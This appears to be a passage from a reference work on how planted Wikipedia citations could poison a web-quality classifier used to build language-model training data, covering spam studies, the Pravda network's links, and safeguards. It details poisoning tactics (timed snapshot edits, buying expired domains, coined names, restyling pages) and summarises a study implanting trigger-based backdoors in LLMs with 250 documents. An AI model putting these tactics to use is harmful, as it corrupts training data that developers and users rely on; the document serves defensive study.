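West and his coauthors trained a program to separate spam links from good ones, using more than 40 measurements of each link. The measurements came from three sources, and the researchers also tested each group separately. The score in the table is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen spam link as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

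| Information the detector used | Score |
|---|---|
| The linked page itself | 0.738 |
| Outside data on the site, such as its traffic and the links pointing to it | 0.866 |
| Wikipedia's records of the edit, the article and the link's history | 0.968 |
| All three | 0.971 |

Using all its information, the detector caught 64 percent of the spam while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the good links, and 71 percent when allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent. The researchers described this as far less accurate than the best email spam filters but comparable to programs that detect vandalism on Wikipedia.

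Even a low rate of false alarms causes many mistakes when most links are good. If we treat the 2,865 rolled-back links as all the spam there was, a detector with these error rates would have caught about 1,830 of them but also flagged about 930 good links, so about one flagged link in three would have been legitimate. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because the true amount of spam is unknown. The researchers asked Wikipedia's community for permission to let the program undo the worst links automatically. In the meantime, they added its scores to STiki, a tool that shows volunteers the most suspicious edits first.

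The weak result for the linked page matters most for a quality classifier, which also judges a page by its contents. Spam pages contained only 3 percent more marketing language than good ones, and their words were slightly shorter. Their titles were also shorter, although site owners seeking search traffic often write long ones. The researchers suggested that the person adding a link may often not run the linked site, and could instead be promoting a person or a cause.

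A word-based classifier like RedPajama's would probably do better than this part of the detector, which used crude measures such as page size and the number of images. But the experiment suggests that many pages behind bad links looked much like pages behind good ones. The detector identified spam mostly by who had linked to the site and how the edit was made, both of which a quality classifier ignores. A typical good page had about 850 links from elsewhere on the web, compared with 20 for a typical spam page.

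### How long spam links lasted

In a companion paper, *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011), West, Chang and colleagues studied how many readers saw a spam link before someone removed it. They concluded that ordinary spam performed poorly because Wikipedia's volunteers usually removed the links before many readers saw them.

The Signpost's *Recent research* (2011) summarized how the paper divides the work of catching link spam into stages. The first is the spam blacklist, which then held about 17,000 patterns. Next come volunteers who watch recent changes, often reacting within seconds, and then those with the article on their watchlists, who take between minutes and days. Ordinary readers are the last who can notice the spam.

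A precise lifetime is available only for links the researchers placed themselves. In 2010, one of them placed links to a fake online pharmacy, which could not take payments, to test whether a more aggressive kind of spam could make money. *Spamming for Science* (West, Hayati and colleagues, 2012) reports that the 341 links lasted an average of 93 seconds and that about 14,000 people saw them. The links led to 6,307 visits to the shop and eight attempted purchases worth $1,940, considerably more than the test cost to run.

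The test caused a dispute on Wikipedia. The researcher told The Signpost (2010) that it was an economic study of how many people see a spam link, click on it and buy something. The newspaper later reported that he was temporarily banned and that Wikipedia's arbitration committee lifted the ban. The university's ethics board approved the study only after it had taken place, partly because of a miscommunication, and the researchers told the Wikimedia Foundation about the weakness afterward. The case influenced the research guidelines that the Foundation's research committee drafted later that year.

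A link that lasts 93 seconds has almost no chance of becoming a training label. Snapshots come out about every 15 days, so if someone added such links at random times, about one in 14,000 would be in place when a snapshot captured the article. The chance of any of the 341 links appearing in a snapshot would have been about 2 percent.

That figure applies only to conspicuous advertising. The test links were meant to attract attention immediately, and editors would not mistake a pharmacy advertisement for a source. The 2011 papers show that editors removed obvious spam quickly, but give little indication of how long a relevant reference to a mediocre or biased site would stay.

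### The Pravda network's links on Wikipedia

A more recent case involves pages that look like news. In March 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies online manipulation, published *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. It covers the same pro-Kremlin sites whose pages DFRLab later counted in Common Crawl. These sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, often in machine translation.

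CheckFirst used Wikipedia's API to find articles that linked to the network's sites. It found 1,907 links to 162 different sites, in 1,672 articles across 44 language editions. Each site had about 12 links on average, and few articles had more than one.

| Language edition | Links to the network |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
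| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

The other 35 editions had about 130 links in total. DFRLab and CheckFirst's summary, *“Pravda” Network*, both call these figures links in some places and articles in others. They must be links, because the nine editions in the table add up to 1,777, more than the 1,672 articles in the whole study.

Russian and Ukrainian account for almost four fifths of the links. Only the 133 English links could matter to a classifier built like RedPajama's.

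The site with the most links was crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network. Many other links went to older sites aimed at Ukraine. English Wikipedia articles also cited newer addresses such as news-pravda.com and pravda-en.com. Editors on other Wikipedias, especially the Chinese one, cited some of the English-language sites.

DFRLab reports that the number of new links grew exponentially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. New links peaked in October 2022, May and July 2023, and September 2024 on Russian Wikipedia, and in December 2022, September 2023, and January 2024 on Ukrainian Wikipedia. The report's text does not give yearly totals.

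Some of this growth could be an effect of the method. Wikipedia's link search returns only links that are in articles now. If CheckFirst used it, the counts for earlier years would be too low, because editors have had more time to remove older links. The war also gave editors many more events to document, and the network opened more sites in this period. We would expect some growth even without a deliberate campaign, though none of this rules one out.

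If the search did return only current links, those from the October 2022 peak had been in place for more than two years when CheckFirst found them, far longer than the 93 seconds that the pharmacy links lasted. However, editors may have deleted other links to the network in the meantime, and we don't know how many.

DFRLab does not report how editors responded to the links before or after the study. It also does not say how many of the links supported a claim and how many appeared in articles about propaganda, where linking to the network might be appropriate.

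### Who added them

The network may have placed some of these links itself, and ordinary editors may have added others after finding a page that seemed to support what they were writing. The report considers coordination more likely, citing similar biographical material in several languages and the timing of the peaks. It suggests that someone used the sources strategically to shape the record of the war, and interprets the links in Bashkir and Tatar, two minority languages of Russia, as a sign that the domestic audience was a target.

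All of these patterns also have ordinary explanations. Volunteers often translate articles from one Wikipedia to another and copy the references, which would produce the same biographies with the same sources in several languages. Peaks in new links could follow events in the war. A few enthusiastic editors could account for all 28 links in Bashkir and all 25 in Tatar.

The Ukrainian links are particularly hard to explain as pro-Kremlin placement. Many of the articles document Russian military losses and attacks, and DFRLab found that they openly use words such as "invasion" and "war". A propagandist would have little reason to help list Russian casualties, but an editor who needed a source for a soldier's death might well cite a local news aggregator without knowing who ran it.

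DFRLab notes that the sites may offer a way around restrictions on Russian outlets such as RT. An editor who sympathizes with the Kremlin could cite the network's copy of a story because other editors would object to the original. That editor would be pushing a point of view but might have no connection to the network.

The evidence so far cannot separate these groups, because the study counted links without reporting which accounts added them. Edit histories would allow a better test. In the 2011 data, 40 percent of spam links came from an editor who had added all the recent links to the same domain, compared with 15 percent of good links. If a few accounts with little other activity added most of the Pravda links, that would be good evidence of an organized effort. If the links came from hundreds of established editors with varied interests, careless sourcing would be more likely. CheckFirst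 published its data, so others could run this test.

Editors also link to the network to criticize it. The same study looked at Community Notes on X, where users add context to misleading posts. It found 153 notes from late 2023 to early 2025 that linked to the network, most of them to debunk a claim or show its Russian origin.

### Links from the rest of the web

Evidence from outside Wikipedia makes it more plausible that many people cite the network by accident. In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London organization that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside sites that linked to at least one of the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts then read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English.

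They judged that 81 percent of these pages treated the network's article as a credible source. Another 11 percent mentioned that it was Russian but not that it belonged to an influence operation, and only 3 percent properly explained the connection. The remaining 5 percent had the link in a marginal place such as the comments. Thirty-four of the sites that treated the articles as reliable, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, had more than a million visits a month.

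Only about 5 percent of the pages were on sites connected to the Russian state. More than three quarters were on sites that mainly publish commentary, and nearly 20 percent belonged to news organizations, universities, fact-checkers or nonprofits. About 40 percent had headlines mentioning Russia or Ukraine. ISD's explanation is that the network publishes so much on these subjects that writers searching for a source easily come across it.

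The same thing could happen to a volunteer looking for a source for a Wikipedia article. Newsrooms with editors and fact-checkers cited these pages, so some well-meaning volunteers probably did too. The comparison is imperfect, because ISD read only one page per site and could not ask why the writers had chosen the links. Another difference is that ISD studied the English-language web, whereas most of the Wikipedia links are in Russian and Ukrainian.

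ISD describes 87 sites in the network, fewer than the 162 that CheckFirst found on Wikipedia alone, presumably because the two organizations group addresses differently. Their totals are therefore not directly comparable.

### Copies in Common Crawl

DFRLab returned to the network in its audit of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. The network's archived English-language pages rose to roughly 40,000, a much larger increase than anything on Wikipedia but still very little of the archive. DFRLab nevertheless expects the pages to affect what future models say about subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. This is a forecast, because most of the network's pages appeared after the December 2023 cutoff of Llama 3.1, the model the researchers tested.

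DFRLab thinks the number of archived pages rose partly because the crawler had begun to treat the site as more valuable. Common Crawl ranks sites partly by the links that point to them, so the citations ISD counted may have contributed, though neither organisation tested this. If the citations did contribute, a careless link from a news site could help bring more of the network's pages into the archive without any classifier.

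The audit also covers Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that publish state media stories on sites made to look like independent news outlets. Common Crawl had archived many of the sites' pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

Paid press releases on the Glassbridge sites did not depend on scripts, so their text did reach the archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the opening of a 2023 release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War, and the model reproduced the release almost word for word. It also reproduced the phone numbers and web addresses of companies in other releases. Whatever filter Meta applied evidently let some promotional text through, perhaps because press releases use much of the vocabulary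 of news.

### Paid editing

Someone who edits for a client can change an article's references without adding anything that looks like spam. A company might prefer that an article cite a favorable profile instead of a critical investigation. If both appeared in respected newspapers, replacing one with the other would look like ordinary editing, and readers would see only a change in emphasis.

The 2011 studies provide almost no evidence about organised link placement. Their spam set left out edits that also changed other text in the article, as paid editors' edits usually do, and it relied on trusted editors to roll back blatant abuse. Paid contributors must disclose their work, but a count of disclosures would miss those who break the rule, and they matter most here.

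Paid editing does not necessarily affect the training label. If one newspaper report replaces another, the classifier still learns nearly the same words. The effect is larger if a client's press release or company page replaces independent reporting, though Wikipedia already links to many company sites.

### Lapsed addresses that others take over

A link can also become spam without any edit to the article. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, someone else can register it and publish something different at the same address. In *Securing Wiki Platforms Against Malicious Contributions* (2012), West observed that people check web addresses mainly when someone posts them, although the page at an address can later change and may become malicious. He listed the problem as a subject for future research.

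English Wikipedia handles cited addresses that stop working or change hands through its citation templates, the forms that editors fill in to create footnotes. These have fields for the original address, an archived copy and the current state of the original. If an editor marks the original as "dead", the footnote links to the archived copy first but keeps a link to the original. If an editor marks it as "usurped", meaning that someone else has taken over the address, the footnote links only to the archived copy.

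A program called InternetArchiveBot looks for links that no longer work and adds archived copies. A domain with a new owner is harder to detect because the link still loads a working page. Somebody usually has to open the link and notice that the content has changed, for example that a local newspaper's site now advertises a casino.

The repair protects readers but may not protect a training set, because an address marked as usurped stays in the article's source text, where a pipeline that collects every address from a snapshot would still find it. If the pipeline downloaded both addresses from a repaired footnote, it would get the original report from the archive and the casino's advertising from the old address, and would label both as pages that Wikipedia cites. Nothing in the published descriptions of LLaMA or RedPajama suggests that their developers took the marking into account.

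### Links meant for a classifier

Most of the motives in these studies are older than language models. Spammers wanted visitors and sales, and some people who added links seem to have wanted to promote a cause. The Pravda network is the closest case to a seeder. DFRLab and CheckFirst warned that its links on Wikipedia could affect models because models train on Wikipedia's articles, but they did not discuss the use of cited pages as examples of good text.

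None of these studies reports anyone adding citations to influence a quality classifier. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because none of the researchers was looking for it. Unless someone admitted to it, the best clue would probably be a pattern across many edits, such as a group of accounts repeatedly citing pages by the same author or in the same unusual style.

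## How much one citation can change the classifier

Suppose a seeder's link stays on English Wikipedia until a developer repeats RedPajama's recipe. Published figures allow a rough estimate of how that link would affect the new classifier. A link added today cannot affect a classifier that finished training in 2023. The estimates in this section rest on simplifying assumptions and are this reference's own arithmetic unless a source is credited.

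### The chance of entering the positive set

Weber and colleagues extracted 38 million addresses and crawled 300,000 pages. If they chose the pages uniformly at random, each address had about a 0.8 percent chance of being crawled. Someone planting links in Wikipedia would need to link to 88 different pages for an even chance of getting at least one into the positive set, and about 380 for a 95 percent chance.

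The real chance would fall to 0.4 percent if half of the 300,000 pages were negative examples. It would rise to 2 percent if the crawler kept trying addresses until it had 300,000 working pages and only 39 percent of the addresses worked, as Barham and colleagues found with theirs.

An uneven sample could matter much more. Wikimedia's software writes snapshots in order of article number, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), and low numbers mostly belong to older articles. A developer who took the first 300,000 addresses in the file would include every link from the low-numbered articles and none from the rest.

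### The effect on a common word

The classifier has one weight per word and averages the weights of the words on a page. A simple way to approximate a word's weight is the log-ratio, the natural logarithm of the word's frequency on cited pages divided by its frequency on random pages. A word equally common on both has a log-ratio of zero, and one twice as common on cited pages has a log-ratio of 0.69. Training won't produce exactly these numbers, but it pushes the weights in the same direction.

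If every page has 1,000 words, the positive set has 300 million words. That length is reasonable, since Weber and colleagues report that the pages in CCNet's head and middle averaged about 1,500 tokens, or very roughly 1,100 words. If a fairly common word such as "people" makes up one in every 1,000 words on cited pages, it appears 300,000 times in the positive set.

If one seeded page uses "people" ten times and replaces an ordinary page that used it once, the count rises from 300,000 to 300,009, and the log-ratio rises by 0.00003. If "people" tends to cluster, say by appearing ten times on one page in ten and not at all on the rest, then drawing a different random sample of 300,000 pages would typically move the log-ratio by about 0.005, roughly 180 times as much.

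A seeder with many pages can do better. If the seeder's pages make up a share *s* of the positive set and use a word *m* times as often as the average cited page, the word's log-ratio rises by

ln(1 + *s* · (*m* − 1)).

To raise the log-ratio of "people" by 0.1 with pages that use the word ten times as often as usual, *s* has to be about 1.2 percent, or 3,500 of the 300,000 pages. If the draw is even, the seeder would need about 450,000 links, or about one in every 85 on English Wikipedia.

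The table varies the assumptions about the word while keeping the target of 0.1.

| Frequency on cited pages | Frequency on the seeder's pages | Sampled pages needed | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 32,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3,500 | 450,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1,700 | 210,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 320 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 32 | 4,000 |

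It is much easier to change how the classifier treats rare words, because few other pages use them. The upper rows apply to a seeder who wants to promote a general style of writing, which depends on ordinary verbs and connecting words.

A smaller positive set doesn't help the seeder on average. With 30,000 pages instead of 300,000, one sampled page would move a weight ten times as far, but each linked page would be a tenth as likely to be sampled. Longer pages don't help much, since fastText divides each training step by the length of the page. The steps also shrink when the classifier already scores a page accurately, so a seeded page that reads like a typical news report would move the weights less than a simple count suggests.

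A seeder could also gain control of many links at once by buying lapsed domains that articles still link to. In 13 published datasets that list web addresses, mostly of images, Carlini and colleagues found that between 0.09 and 6.48 percent of the data was on expired domains. If the figure for Wikipedia's links were 0.5 percent and one buyer bought every such domain, that buyer would supply about 1,500 of the 300,000 pages, less than half of what the example with "people" requires. Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets and found no evidence that anyone had bought domains to tamper with the data.

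### From a word's weight to a page's score

Raising one word's weight by 0.1 raises a page's log-odds by only 0.001 if the word makes up one in 100 of the page's words. If the seeder's style consists of ten such words, which together make up a tenth of every page, the same 450,000 links would raise all ten weights, and a page in that style would gain 0.01 in log-odds. Near RedPajama's threshold of 0.25, that adds about 0.002 to the score, so only pages that scored between 0.248 and 0.25 would benefit.

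Lucy and colleagues published figures that help to estimate how many pages that is. When they ran their rebuilt Wikipedia-reference classifier on ordinary websites, the lowest tenth of pages scored below 0.0024 and the highest tenth scored at least 0.383. In log-odds, the middle 80 percent of pages lie between about −6.0 and −0.5. If they were spread evenly over that range, a log-odds gain of 0.01 would move about 0.14 percent of the seeder's pages over the threshold. Someone with 100,000 pages would get around 140 more of them into the corpus, which would have roughly 600 million others if RedPajama-V1's pages averaged 1,500 tokens.

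This estimate could be too low. If the classifier simply averaged log-ratios, a page would reach log-odds of −6 only if its typical word were about 400 times rarer on cited pages than on random ones, which is hard to believe. The rebuilt classifier is a logistic regression and doesn't work exactly like fastText, but its scores suggest that training can make the weights much larger than the log-ratios. If they were ten times larger, the seeder would gain about 1.4 percent of the pages from the 450,000 links.

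With one link instead of 450,000, pages in the seeder's style would gain only about 0.00003 in log-odds, even if the developer sampled the linked page and even with the tenfold stretch. A seeder would need to publish about 240,000 pages to expect one extra page to pass.

### A name that nobody else uses

By contrast, if a word appears on only one training page, such as the coined name of a movement or product, one citation could be enough to give it a large weight. No other page in the training set affects that word's weight directly.

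Suppose the cited page has 1,000 words and contains the name 20 times. The random pages never contain it, so the log-ratio would be infinite. A common remedy is to add one to each count, which gives ln(21/1), or about 3.0. This is higher than any of the invented weights in the earlier example, such as +1.8 for "court".

A weight of 3.0 helps only pages that contain the name, and only in proportion to how often they repeat it.

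| Page that uses the name | Gain in log-odds | Score, if it was 0.24 before |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 words | 0.06 | 0.251 |
| Every 200 words | 0.015 | 0.243 |
| Once in 1,000 words | 0.003 | 0.2405 |

A page that uses the name in about every other sentence could therefore cross the 0.25 threshold if it had narrowly missed before. An essay in the same style without the name would gain nothing. A critic's page that attacked the movement by name would gain as much as the seeder's own.

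The figure of 3.0 is probably too high. In a classifier with one weight per word, trained for five passes with a learning rate that falls from 0.5 to zero, the name's weight ends up at about 0.01. FastText adjusts its word vectors and its linear layer separately, which can make the training steps much larger, so the true weight is hard to predict without training the model. A developer can also set fastText to ignore words that occur fewer than a set number of times. The page can affect the classifier only if the developer samples it, and an even draw would sample one link in 127.

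### Links that don't last

Snapshots come about every 15 days, so if someone adds a link at a random moment and it stays for less time than that, the chance that a snapshot includes it is roughly its lifetime divided by 15 days.

Carlini and colleagues measured how long reversed edits typically lasted on English Wikipedia, using other people's edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and making none themselves. About half of the reversals came within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, and vandalism took 2.5 hours on average to detect. The pharmacy links in the 2010 experiment lasted 93 seconds on average.

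| Time the link stays | Chance that a snapshot includes it | Chance that it also enters the positive set |
|---|---|---|
| 93 seconds | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 2.5 hours | 1 in 150 | 1 in 18,500 |
| 1 day | 1 in 15 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 week | 1 in 2 | 1 in 275 |
| A month or more | Certain | 1 in 127 |

The last column assumes that the developer uses the snapshot that contains the link. A pipeline like RedPajama's uses only one snapshot, and roughly 24 come out each year, so it would still miss most of the short-lived links that appear in a snapshot.

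Carlini and colleagues showed that copying Wikipedia for a snapshot takes nearly a day and follows a predictable pattern, so a carefully timed edit can enter the snapshot even if an editor reverses it soon afterward. They estimated that well-timed vandalism could have reached 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, ignoring account blocks and limits on how fast one person can edit.

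This is a serious problem for anyone who trains on the articles, since the vandal's text goes into the data. It matters less for a classifier trained on cited pages. Good timing would raise a quickly removed link's chance of being captured from about one in 150 to perhaps one in 15, but the developer would still sample only one address in 127. The page also has to be online later, when the crawler visits.

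A relevant reference that no editor objects to doesn't need to be timed. The reversal data cover only reversed edits, so they don't show how long such references stay.

### The Pravda network's links

A recipe like RedPajama's would sample only from English Wikipedia, which had 133 of the links to the Pravda network that DFRLab and CheckFirst counted. If each of those links led to a different working page, a uniform random sample would include about one of the pages on average, with a 65 percent chance of including at least one. The count dates from March 2025, two years after RedPajama's snapshot, so these estimates apply to repeating the recipe with those links in place.

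One page among 300,000 would move the weight of a common word by 0.00003, even if the network used the word ten times as often as other cited sites. If the developer happened to sample all 133 pages, the weight would move by 0.004, slightly less than it would move if the developer drew a different random sample. Some of the links probably have even less effect because they lead to older sites aimed at Ukraine, whose pages may not be in English. DFRLab found that the English articles citing the network covered the widest range of subjects of any edition, so the cited pages may not share much vocabulary.

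Publishing in bulk could even count against the network. Its English-language site had roughly 40,000 pages in Common Crawl by late 2025. If all of them were in one release the size of the August 2026 crawl, a random sample of 300,000 pages would contain about six of them, and the developer would label all six as negative examples. Words that only the network uses would then appear on about six negative pages and one positive page, and the classifier would learn to give lower scores to pages that contain them.

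### Why a few hundred documents can be enough for a language model

These results may seem to conflict with research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a hidden behavior with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for their largest model. One page in a positive set of 300,000 is a larger share, at 0.0003 percent.

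Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it failed with 100. Whether models learned a different behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger, also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

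The share probably didn't matter mainly because of the trigger. Clean documents don't contain it, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against the rule it has learned. The word "people", by contrast, appears 300,000 times in the positive set and many times in the random pages. Each use affects the word's weight, so a seeder has to supply a certain share of the uses to change the weight.

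A language model can learn to produce gibberish after a trigger without changing its other behavior. But the classifier adds up one weight per word, so it can't learn to favor a word only when a particular author uses it. If the weight of "people" rises, it rises for every page on the web, including those competing with the seeder's for a place in the corpus.

The coined name is the closest thing to a trigger in a word-based classifier. Its weight depends mainly on how often it occurs on the seeder's page, and a larger training set doesn't dilute it. In that respect, the finding about a constant number of documents carries over. But the name usually has less effect than a trigger, which can change everything a language model writes next. The name's weight is only one term in an average, and the rest of the page usually outweighs it.

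Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text. They noticed that putting more poisoned examples into each step made the attack less efficient. If something similar holds for fastText, one cited page would supply one step per pass through the training data, or five in all if the developer makes five passes, as Joulin and colleagues did.

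The researchers tested only a few simple behaviors, and further training on clean text weakened the language-switching behavior. They didn't test whether behaviors implanted in pretraining survive the later training that makes a model safe to release. They put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a seeder's pages would first have to get through the filters. A page of random tokens would probably do badly under CCNet's perplexity ranking.

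### When one citation would be enough

A single citation would have far more effect under other designs. An admission list like OpenAI's for WebText would admit a seeder's page if the snapshot contained one link to it. If the list admitted whole sites instead of single pages, the same link could admit everything the seeder had published on that site, which for the Pravda network's English-language site would be tens of thousands of pages.

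One citation could also have a noticeable effect if the positive set were very small, provided that it was small because the developer chose from few links. In the example with "people", one page can raise the weight by 0.1 if the set has no more than 86 pages. A developer might end up with such a set by using only the references in a few admired articles. Smaller languages have a milder version of the same risk. CheckFirst found 28 links to the network on Bashkir Wikipedia. If somebody built a Bashkir classifier from 10,000 cited pages, 28 of them from those links, a word that the network used ten times as often as usual would gain about 0.025. That is a small change, but far larger than the 133 English links could cause.

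A developer could also weight pages by site. If each page from certain trusted sites were repeated 1,000 times during training, and a seeder published on one of those sites, a single sampled page would count for about 0.3 percent of the positive set and raise the weight of "people" by about 0.03. A rule that added a bonus to every page on any site that Wikipedia cites would have a much larger effect, because one link would raise the score of every page there, however little the classifier had learned from the linked page.

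A filter could also keep any page that closely resembles at least one positive example, without averaging over all of them. A single positive example would then be enough to let in pages that imitate it.

Neither LLaMA's description nor RedPajama's mentions any of these designs. Both describe one linear classifier trained on a large set of pages, which gives a single link about the least influence of any design. The main reason for doubt is that RedPajama's description doesn't explain how 300,000 pages were chosen from 38 million. A very uneven choice could have given a few links much more influence than the rest.

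### Writing in the favored style

A seeder can usually gain more by changing the page than by changing the classifier. In the earlier example, "shoes" had a weight of −1.6 and "court" a weight of +1.8. Replacing a word like "shoes" with a word like "court" three times on a 1,000-word page raises its log-odds by 0.01, as much as the 450,000 links did for a page in the seeder's style. If training scales up the weights, both effects grow by the same factor, so the comparison still holds.

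In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's restyling experiment, 5 to 7 percent of the rewritten pages newly passed the threshold, compared with an estimated 0.14 to 1.4 percent for the 450,000 links. The comparison is loose because they tested a different kind of classifier. They warn that malicious actors could use restyling to get past filters.

Restyling also avoids most of the obstacles in this section, although a page's subject still limits its score. The seeder can restyle every page at once, without needing an editor to approve a citation, the citation to appear in the right snapshot, or the developer to sample the page. Because RedPajama's classifier is free to download, the seeder can also score each draft before publishing it. A seeder who relied on a citation would probably never find out whether the developer had sampled the page.

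## Ways to make cited pages a safer training label

A developer who keeps using citations as labels can clean the list of links before training, which would remove some planted links and some of the error pages, advertisements and hoaxes that get in by accident. Checking links can't stop a seeder from restyling pages, because the classifier scores only words. RedPajama's description mentions none of the safeguards below. The evidence for them comes from studies of Wikipedia's references, which can show roughly how many links a safeguard removes but not how the resulting classifier would behave.

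### Links that stay in several snapshots

A developer could keep a link only if it appears in three monthly snapshots in a row. This would remove almost everything that editors reverse, since 90 percent of reversals come within a day. Planting a link with a well-timed edit would also be much harder, because the person would have to add the link again just before each snapshot, and repeatedly adding one address is the kind of abuse that gets a site blacklisted.

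The main loss is pages that editors cited in the last two months, which are probably a small share of the total. The developer also has to download any snapshot it needs within a couple of months because, according to Barham and colleagues, Wikimedia regularly deletes old ones. Their pipeline processes only the articles that have changed, so later runs take little compute.

The rule does not exclude links that nobody objects to. Some of the Pravda network's links had probably been in place for more than two years when CheckFirst counted them, so they would pass easily.

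### A limit on pages from one site

A few sites supply a large number of Wikipedia's links. Google Books appears on about 583,000 pages of English Wikipedia, YouTube on 231,000 and The Guardian on 185,000, according to figures a developer posted in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Investigate technical feasibility of surfacing Reference Score suggestions within Suggestion Mode*. If each of those pages linked to a different address, a uniform random sample like RedPajama's would include very roughly 4,600 pages from Google Books and 1,500 from The Guardian. A limit of 100 pages per site would reduce the influence of any one publisher.

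This limit would also make large campaigns harder. In the earlier estimate, a seeder needed about 3,500 sampled pages to raise the weight of "people" by 0.1, which would take at least 35 sites under the limit. But Wikipedia linked to 162 sites in the Pravda network, about 12 times each, so the limit would not affect that network.

Limiting how much each site contributes shifts the positive set from newspapers that many editors know to small sites that few have looked at. The developer also has to decide what counts as one site, since a blogging platform can host thousands of unrelated authors.

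### Dropping blacklisted and deprecated sites

Filtering out pages from sites that Wikipedia editors have blacklisted or deprecated is the easiest safeguard, but it removes very little. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) tracked references to these sites on English Wikipedia from 2010 to 2020, using the perennial sources list, where editors record their verdicts on publications they have repeatedly argued about. These sites accounted for less than 1 percent of references throughout, which would be fewer than 3,000 pages in a set of 300,000.

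Editors have already done much of this work. The share of articles citing the riskiest listed sites fell to about a fifth of its earlier level after the list appeared in 2018. The share citing sites on three outside lists of unreliable websites hardly changed, so a developer might remove more unreliable pages by also filtering with one of those lists.

A developer could also drop the much larger group that editors call "generally unreliable". That would remove YouTube, whose pages have little prose anyway, but also ResearchGate, where editors often find free copies of peer-reviewed papers.

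### Keeping only footnotes

Keeping only links from footnotes would exclude most official home pages, since these usually sit in the infobox or the "External links" section. In the 2011 data from the University of Pennsylvania, a similar rule that kept only links in the citation format would have removed 92 percent of the spam links, but also 46 percent of the good ones. A seeder who knows the rule can get around it by putting the link in a footnote.

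Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells bulk access to Wikipedia's content on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, now does much of the work of finding citations. Its *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* describes a format that lists the citations in each paragraph and connects each one to a record of its source. The record gives the type of source and details such as its title, its address and the date an editor last opened it. The service offers this format for single articles in every language and, in a test version, for whole snapshots in six. The sample record is for a page of critics' reviews of a video game, which is a legitimate source but not an obvious example of good writing.

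Footnotes are also less common in some languages. In *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) looked at featured articles, the ones editors rank highest, in ten languages. The typical German article had citations on 23 percent of its sentences, compared with 40 to 57 percent in the other nine languages. German articles often list their literature at the end without tying it to particular sentences, so a rule that counts only footnoted sources would discard many good ones.

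### Checking that the page supports the sentence

A developer could have a language model compare each cited page with the sentence that cites it. This would catch error pages and expired domains that now host casino ads. It would also catch some hoaxes, because their claims would contradict the article.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, ran a check of this kind on 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each cited sentence into single claims, find up to three relevant sentences in the source for each claim, and score the support from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (full support). In the sample they analyzed, 26.5 percent of claims scored zero or below.

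Fewer than a quarter of the citations may be bad, because many of the biographies rely on books and paywalled articles that the researchers couldn't include, and editors sometimes put the relevant footnote on a neighboring sentence. The judgments are also uncertain. In a trial on 160 claims, human annotators' agreement was only 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's answers raised it to 0.65, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

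A sensible rule would drop a page only if it supported none of the claims it was cited for. Walden and colleagues' data had between five and six claims per source. At that rate, checking 300,000 pages would take about 1.7 million judgments, a small job compared with training a large model. An accurate page would pass even if its author had planted the citation.

A simpler fix for lapsed addresses is to use the date in the citation to fetch an archived copy from around the time the editor read the page. But the Internet Archive limits how fast one user can download, which slowed Barham and colleagues.

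### Rating sites by how editors treat them

Most of these safeguards treat an unlisted site the same as any other. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, tried to rate any cited site from Wikipedia's editing records. Their model doesn't look at the site's text, so it can run on any language edition.

They collected the full edit histories of 84,027 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, along with 335,809 versions of those articles in other languages. For each site they calculated 52 features of three kinds:

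- **Popularity**: how many articles cite the site, or once did.
- **Permanence**: how long its links stay, in days and in numbers of edits.
- **Editors**: how many people added or removed the site, and how many of them had registered accounts.

One permanence feature is the share of days that a site has been in an article since someone first added it. For a site added 100 days ago, removed after 30 days and restored 20 days ago, the share is (30 + 20) / 100, or 0.5. The model combines the features by adding up the outputs of many simple rules that each test one feature against a cutoff.

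In the English-language climate articles, the most informative feature was the probability that the person who finally removed a site had a registered account, and a high probability pointed to an unreliable site. The next two features measured how long links stayed, and longer stays pointed to reliable sites.

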